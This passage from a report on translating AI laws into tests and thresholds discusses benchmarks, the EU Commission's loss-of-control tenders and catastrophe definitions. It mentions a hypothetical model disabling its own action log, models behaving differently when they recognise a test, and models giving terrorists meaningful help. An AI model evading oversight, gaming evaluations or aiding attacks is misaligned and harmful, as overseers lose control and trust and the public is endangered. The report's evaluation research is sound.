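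The reply is strong for misuse by criminals, but it still does not excuse developers, because if the $5 million safeguard delays the attacks by two years, the hospitals have two more years to prepare. The reply is much weaker for harms that a company causes through its own product. If a company's model gives women worse salary advice, the company can correct the model, and training a million women to distrust it makes little sense. Bengio and colleagues themselves present resilience as an extra layer of defence that complements safeguards.

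### What one could measure

Gandhi and colleagues have tried to make resilience measurable for a whole country. They look for indicators of the conditions that make harm more likely, the ability to respond straight after a shock, and longer-term preparation. For cyberattacks, they suggest indicators such as how much a country relies on digital services, how quickly people install security updates, and how many cybersecurity specialists it is training.

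Some of these are loose proxies. For example, the number of people who use GitHub, a website where programmers share code, could stand in for the number of cybersecurity professionals, so a country with many web designers and few security specialists would look well prepared. The researchers also considered defining vulnerability more exactly, as the harm that would occur if society did not respond, but decided that this definition would be too hard to use.

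A trial of the method on Australia identified several possible improvements, such as larger medical stockpiles and better training for chemical and biological emergencies. It could not show whether Australia was resilient enough, because there was neither a target nor comparable scores for other countries. Much of the available information was also out of date or came from rankings, which show only whether one country does better than another.

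Simons and colleagues adapted the method to measure what a company contributes to society's resilience. They chose 16 indicators for companies that sell AI agents, such as whether customers can stop an agent quickly and whether the company repairs the harm its agents cause. They then searched 21 public Microsoft documents for 306 keywords and kept 142 relevant passages.

The documents covered resilience most where it also served Microsoft's business, for example in security products and tests of what agents can do. They gave less coverage to firm limits, duties to shut agents down in an emergency, compensation for people harmed and public reporting of incidents. Risk thresholds accounted for 25 of the 142 relevant passages, more than any other indicator, yet commitments to limits that the company would not cross were among the weak points. How often a company mentions a subject is therefore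 a poor guide to what it has promised. The study covers only one company's published statements, and the researchers could not check whether Microsoft does what it describes.

The financial rules suggest a more direct approach. They use impact tolerances, which are stated limits of the kind the Australian trial lacked. A government could decide that emergency hospital care must resume within 12 hours of a cyberattack, disconnect a few hospitals' computers in a planned exercise and measure how long recovery takes. To test DNA screening, inspectors could place orders that companies ought to refuse and count how many the companies fill. Tests like these work for sudden events with a clear beginning, but they would not work for biased salary advice, because nobody could say when the disruption began or ended.

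## What happens when legal terms become tests

A hospital can rehearse its recovery from a cyberattack once someone has defined recovery. Few provisions of the AI Act are that specific, so engineers who want to test a system against the Act first have to work out which provisions they can test.

### Sorting the Act's requirements

Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, did this for the articles on high-risk systems. They split the text at each "shall", "must" and "may", which gave 111 candidate requirements. Then they removed permissions, provisions addressed to public authorities and sentences that only introduce or refer to other requirements, which left 87. Four people with backgrounds in AI engineering and research sorted the remaining requirements into three categories.

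| Category | Example | Requirements | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses a source of risk specific to AI | Training data must be sufficiently representative | 27 (31%) | 0.61 |
| Requires a process | Providers must set up a risk management system | 40 (46%) | 0.66 |
| Requires documentation | Instructions must include the provider's contact details | 20 (23%) | 0.73 |

Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

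κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each decide whether 100 requirements concern an AI risk, and each answers yes for 30. They would agree on about 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 80, kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

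Between pairs of raters, kappa ranged from 0.46 to 0.83. The lowest value was for two raters deciding which requirements address AI risks. With the proportions in the example, 0.46 would mean that they disagreed on about 23 requirements in 100. Agreement across all four raters was also lowest for this category, because deciding whether a sentence addresses a risk specific to AI takes technical judgment, whereas a duty to write something down is easy to recognise.

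The raters were well placed to agree because they worked at the same institution and had practised on 21 of the requirements, revising their instructions until kappa reached 0.61, the usual threshold for "substantial" agreement. On the full set, agreement on the risk category only just reached that threshold. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that agreement shows consistency, not correctness. Engineers, lawyers and auditors, who will all have to apply the Act, would probably agree less with one another.

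The 31% understates how much of the Act is about risk. All 18 requirements in Article 9, on risk management, counted as process, including the duty to test the system. The article requires providers to identify risks and test for them, but doesn't specify what the risks are. The researchers extracted 40 sources of risk from the rest of the Act. Some are specific, such as data poisoning, while others are as broad as "lack of robustness". The list does not explicitly include shifts in data after training, like the one caused by the hospital's new X-ray machine.

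### From the Act to benchmarks

*COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) was the first attempt to turn the Act's requirements into test scores. It dates from October 2024, before the Code of Practice or any harmonised standard existed. It matches the requirements with existing benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. According to *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024), Guldimann and colleagues ran about 27 benchmarks on 12 language models and found that none of the models fully complied. Smaller models generally scored poorly on robustness and safety, and almost all scored poorly on fairness.

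Such scores cannot show that a model is "fully compliant", because the Act sets no pass mark for any benchmark. The suite also combines the duties for high-risk systems with those for general-purpose models, though a given model may not be subject to both. The researchers labelled each requirement so that users could pick the relevant ones, and warn that the suite is not an official auditing tool.

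Some of the Act's language could not be turned into a test. Guldimann and colleagues cite the preamble's phrase "appropriate traceability and explainability". Researchers lacked suitable tools for measuring whether a language model is explainable, and "appropriate" sets no level to reach. Other terms took on a narrower meaning as tests. For resilience, the suite includes a benchmark of whether a model keeps following its rules when users try to persuade it to break them. That is a fair test of one kind of attack, but a model could score perfectly and still be part of a system that takes ten days to recover from a fault.

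The Code of Practice later gave researchers a more specific list, with 13 capabilities and 9 propensities that can contribute to systemic risk. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) counted how many of 194,955 questions from six widely used benchmarks test for them, using a language model to label each question. On a sample of 597 questions, the model's labels agreed with those of human experts with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. The Code has no official mapping from these capabilities and propensities to its four risks, so the researchers made their own.

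| Risk in the Code | All labels | Largest group of labels | Labels for the most direct capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | Giving false information: 104,640 | Manipulating, persuading or deceiving: 642 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 3,396 | Using capabilities harmfully: 1,857 | Knowledge of these weapons: 17 |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | Lawlessness: 1,353 | Offensive cyber skills: 31 |
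| Loss of control | 844 | Misalignment: 813 | Evading human oversight: 0 |

The benchmarks also had no questions on self-replication, automated AI research or collusion between AI systems.

The coverage figure for harmful manipulation, about 88% of the number of questions, is high mostly because Prandi and colleagues counted a wrong answer to an ordinary exam question as false information, and false information as a component of manipulation. The 642 labels for manipulation itself equal about 0.3% of the number of questions. The figure for loss of control also overstates coverage, because most of the misalignment questions came from philosophy exams and tested knowledge of ethical theories. A model could answer them all correctly and still deceive its operators.

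The choice of benchmarks could also explain the zeros. The six benchmarks were mostly general tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the researchers left out more specialised ones, such as the biosecurity tests that OpenAI and Anthropic were already using. The study therefore shows that general benchmarks are poor evidence of compliance, but it doesn't show that nobody was testing for these dangers. According to *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), the Code requires more specific evaluations, which must target a particular systemic risk, follow from scenarios of how it could occur and match the model's expected use.

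### One model, several scores

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) sorts 1,188 items from 19 public safety benchmarks under the Code's four risks and tests 18 models. Because models may have seen public questions during training, it scores them only on reworded versions and simulated work situations. The dashboard gives each model a score out of 100, where higher is safer.

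Users can choose between an average score and a worst-case score, and the models score 14 to 37 points lower on the worst case. If a refusal earns 100 points, a model that refuses four versions of a dangerous request and complies with the fifth averages 80 on that item but gets 0 in the worst case. The average resembles a safety test and the worst case resembles a security test, and the Code's risk categories do not determine which one a company should report.

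A second control sets how much a model's general capability counts against it:

score = *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

Here *s* is the safety score, *c* is the capability score and *w* is the weight that the user chooses. If a capable, well-behaved model has *s* = 80 and *c* = 60, and a weaker, less careful one has *s* = 60 and *c* = 20, the capable model leads 80 to 60 when *w* = 0 but trails 57 to 69 when *w* = 0.5. The Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, which is a reason to give capability some weight, but no legal text specifies how much.

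Emmerson and colleagues also checked whether rewording a question changed what it tested. A human rater judged that 83% of sampled rewordings preserved the original harm, with the lowest rate for harmful manipulation. Of 21 volunteers who tried the dashboard, 20 reported understanding what the score meant, but only 10 reported understanding what it did not represent. This would matter if journalists or officials began to treat the score as a compliance rating.

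Someone also has to decide how bad a result is. The auditing firm Eticas, whose test of email leaks appeared earlier, gives its worst severity rating when a model repeats personal data from its training in at least 30% of trials. If the user supplied the data, the threshold is 60%. Galdon Clavell and colleagues justify the difference by saying that users have some awareness of data they entered themselves. The distinction is reasonable, but the firm chose the cut-offs itself, and a competitor could grade the same 40% leak rate differently.

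### Paying outsiders to measure loss of control

The European Commission has hired specialists to develop its own tests. In 2025 it issued a €9.08 million tender in six lots. Five covered particular risks: the Code's four, plus "sociotechnical risks", as the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported. The lot on loss of control was worth €1.8 million, according to a forum post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*.

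The Commission awarded contracts in late 2025. Three organisations won work on advanced models that could involve loss of control, The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* reported. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, investigates whether AI could cause catastrophic harm. EquiStamp stress-tests models for weaknesses that would allow misuse, and Epoch AI tracks AI progress. FAR.AI leads the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*.

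The procurement records describe loss of control only as something that "may result in large-scale safety or security threats". Contractors have to make this measurable. According to the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice, they hold workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds, and then build evaluation tools. For example, a scenario might test whether a model switches off the log that records its actions, with a threshold of one success in 100 attempts. "Loss of control" would then have a testable meaning, but only for models that fail in roughly that way.

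The contractors cannot interpret the Act with legal authority. Their work supports the AI Office, which may evaluate models under Article 92, while Article 93 lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict a model. Still, the contractors' thresholds could be very influential. EU judges have accepted that the Commission needs room for its own judgment in complex technical evaluations, according to the notes to *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. The AI Office also has limited staff, with just over 40 people in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

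The new tools will be private to the Commission. This makes it harder for developers to train a model on the test questions, a known problem with public benchmarks, but it also keeps outside researchers from checking whether a scenario is realistic. The Commission could publish the thresholds and keep the questions secret. Even then, a model can behave differently when it recognises a test, so good behaviour is weaker evidence than a failure.

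### Fifty casualties or a million deaths

Some researchers have also adopted numbers from the law. A 2026 paper from Harvard's Belfer Center examines how AI could contribute to a major terrorist attack, which it defines as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Stephen Casper, a co-author, said in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that these thresholds come from laws on frontier AI.

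Other researchers set different thresholds for catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), an MIT-led study, surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. It defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey in May and June 2026, combines a low threshold for deaths with a high one for financial losses.

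| | Belfer Center paper | Forecasting Research Institute | Saeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Major AI-enabled terror event | Major AI-driven harm event | Catastrophic outcome |
| People | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | At least 50 killed | More than 1 million killed |
| Money | More than $1 billion | $100 billion | More than $100 billion |
| Money threshold divided by people threshold | $20 million | $2 billion | $100,000 |
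| Intangible harm counts | No | No | Yes |

The fourth row shows how differently the definitions weigh lives against money, although none of the researchers meant to set an exchange rate. An attack that caused 60 casualties would be a major event in the Belfer paper but "substantial" on the MIT-led study's five-point scale, two grades below "catastrophic".

The experts in the MIT-led study judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as usual. The laws require a single incident that arises in a listed way, so these percentages are not minimum estimates for the legal category, even though an event that kills a million people also kills more than 50. The 18 risks include inequality and unemployment, which could cause enormous losses without any such incident.

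Oddly, comparing the two surveys also makes a larger disaster look about as likely as a smaller one, or even likelier. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a one-in-four chance of a major harm event by 2031. If that figure assumes that such an event happens by 2050, as the sentence before it in the survey's report does, the experts' overall chance is about one in six. In the MIT-led study, experts gave a 21.5% chance of a far deadlier catastrophe from "dangerous capabilities" alone by 2030.

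The two panels' estimates do not necessarily conflict. The MIT-led study averages its experts' estimates, so a few very high ones can raise the result, while the forecasting survey reports the median, or middle estimate. The MIT-led study also counts political and social catastrophes in which nobody dies. Saeri and colleagues caution that small changes to their scale could move individual risks above or below 10%. A legislator who quoted their percentages to support a 50-casualty law would be applying them to a question the experts did not answer.

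### Whether the law narrows research

Casper says that AI companies and government institutes are mainly concerned with biological, chemical and cyber risks. The US center's agreements to test models before release also cover these subjects, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*. This focus makes it easy to miss other ways AI can help terrorists. Homeland Security News Wire's *Guardrails Under Test* reports that in a pilot by Tech Against Terrorism, almost a third of models' responses gave meaningful help with preparing terrorist acts. A researcher who interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian extremist group, found that they had used leading AI systems to make bombs more lethal and learn to use captured weapons (Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*).

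Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026), an opinion article, argues that AI companies should treat conventional attacks as seriously as weapons of mass destruction, because terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives. It compares the Boston Marathon bombing with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people, and attributes much of the difference to knowledge and planning.

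California's definition of catastrophic risk has the same gap. It covers a model's help in building weapons only if they are chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. If a model gave expert help with a bomb like the one in Oklahoma City, the attack would fall outside the definition, even though the death toll would be more than three times the threshold. The Belfer paper borrows the casualty figure without the list of weapons, so its definition would cover the bombing.

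The law may not have caused the narrow focus, since the timing suggests that companies chose it first. In December 2023, before the California law or the EU code existed, OpenAI was tracking four risks: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion, according to Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*. It dropped persuasion in April 2025, when it limited its framework to harms such as the death or grave injury of thousands of people.

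In May 2026, OpenAI responded to the new legal requirements with a framework that included harmful manipulation, which covers much of the same ground as persuasion. The EU's code is the more likely reason, because manipulation is not on California's list. In this case, the law widened what a company publicly committed to study, although OpenAI describes its work on manipulation as exploratory. The essay suggests that companies tend to keep risks in their frameworks when they are severe, measurable, easy to audit and cheap to address without losing ground to competitors.

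Prandi and colleagues' counts also suggest that the Code redirects research. The popular benchmarks had over 56,000 labels for discriminatory bias and none for evading oversight, so by listing loss of control, the Code draws attention to something they did not cover. The Commission's tender lot on sociotechnical risks extends beyond the four risks the Code lists.

Even so, legal lists can reinforce a preference for what is easy to test. A TechTarget article argues that security threats get attention first because they fit existing rules and it is easier to assign responsibility for them. The experts in the MIT-led study thought five risks would still carry a chance of catastrophe above 10% even with practical countermeasures. Three of them (environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power) have no close counterpart among the Code's four risks. A developer can't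 detect these three by questioning one model before release, so companies that do all the testing the law requires would still leave them to economists and political scientists.

### What shared categories make comparable

Without shared categories, each company can choose its own measure of danger. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares how three companies approach cyber thresholds. Google DeepMind's threshold depended on how much extra harm a model would be expected to cause, and OpenAI's on what the model could do, so the same model could cross OpenAI's "High" threshold but not Google's. Anthropic, which had earlier put off setting a cyber threshold, dropped the category from its framework in February 2026.

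The researchers tried to translate these legal terms into a common unit, expected harm in dollars. For each kind of attack, they multiplied the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success, then subtracted the harm that would happen without AI. One benchmark was California's $1 billion figure. By their central estimate, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public access allows to keep the extra harm below $1 billion. That implies unrestricted public access would cause about $67 billion in extra harm a year.

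This number is very uncertain because it depends on an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that range, the permitted access would fall from about 7.5% to 0.75%. Anterola and colleagues also admit that their data do not match the law, since the estimate is an annual total that includes spending on defence, while the statute counts property damage from a single incident.

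Their most practical proposal would trigger extra safeguards when a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network from start to finish. This trigger does not depend on the statutory figure. Earlier models never completed the attack, but in spring 2026 GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Companies would have to agree on the number of attempts, because 2 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 56%. They would also have to agree on the computing budget, because models do better with more computation, and two companies with different budgets could test the same model and reach opposite conclusions.
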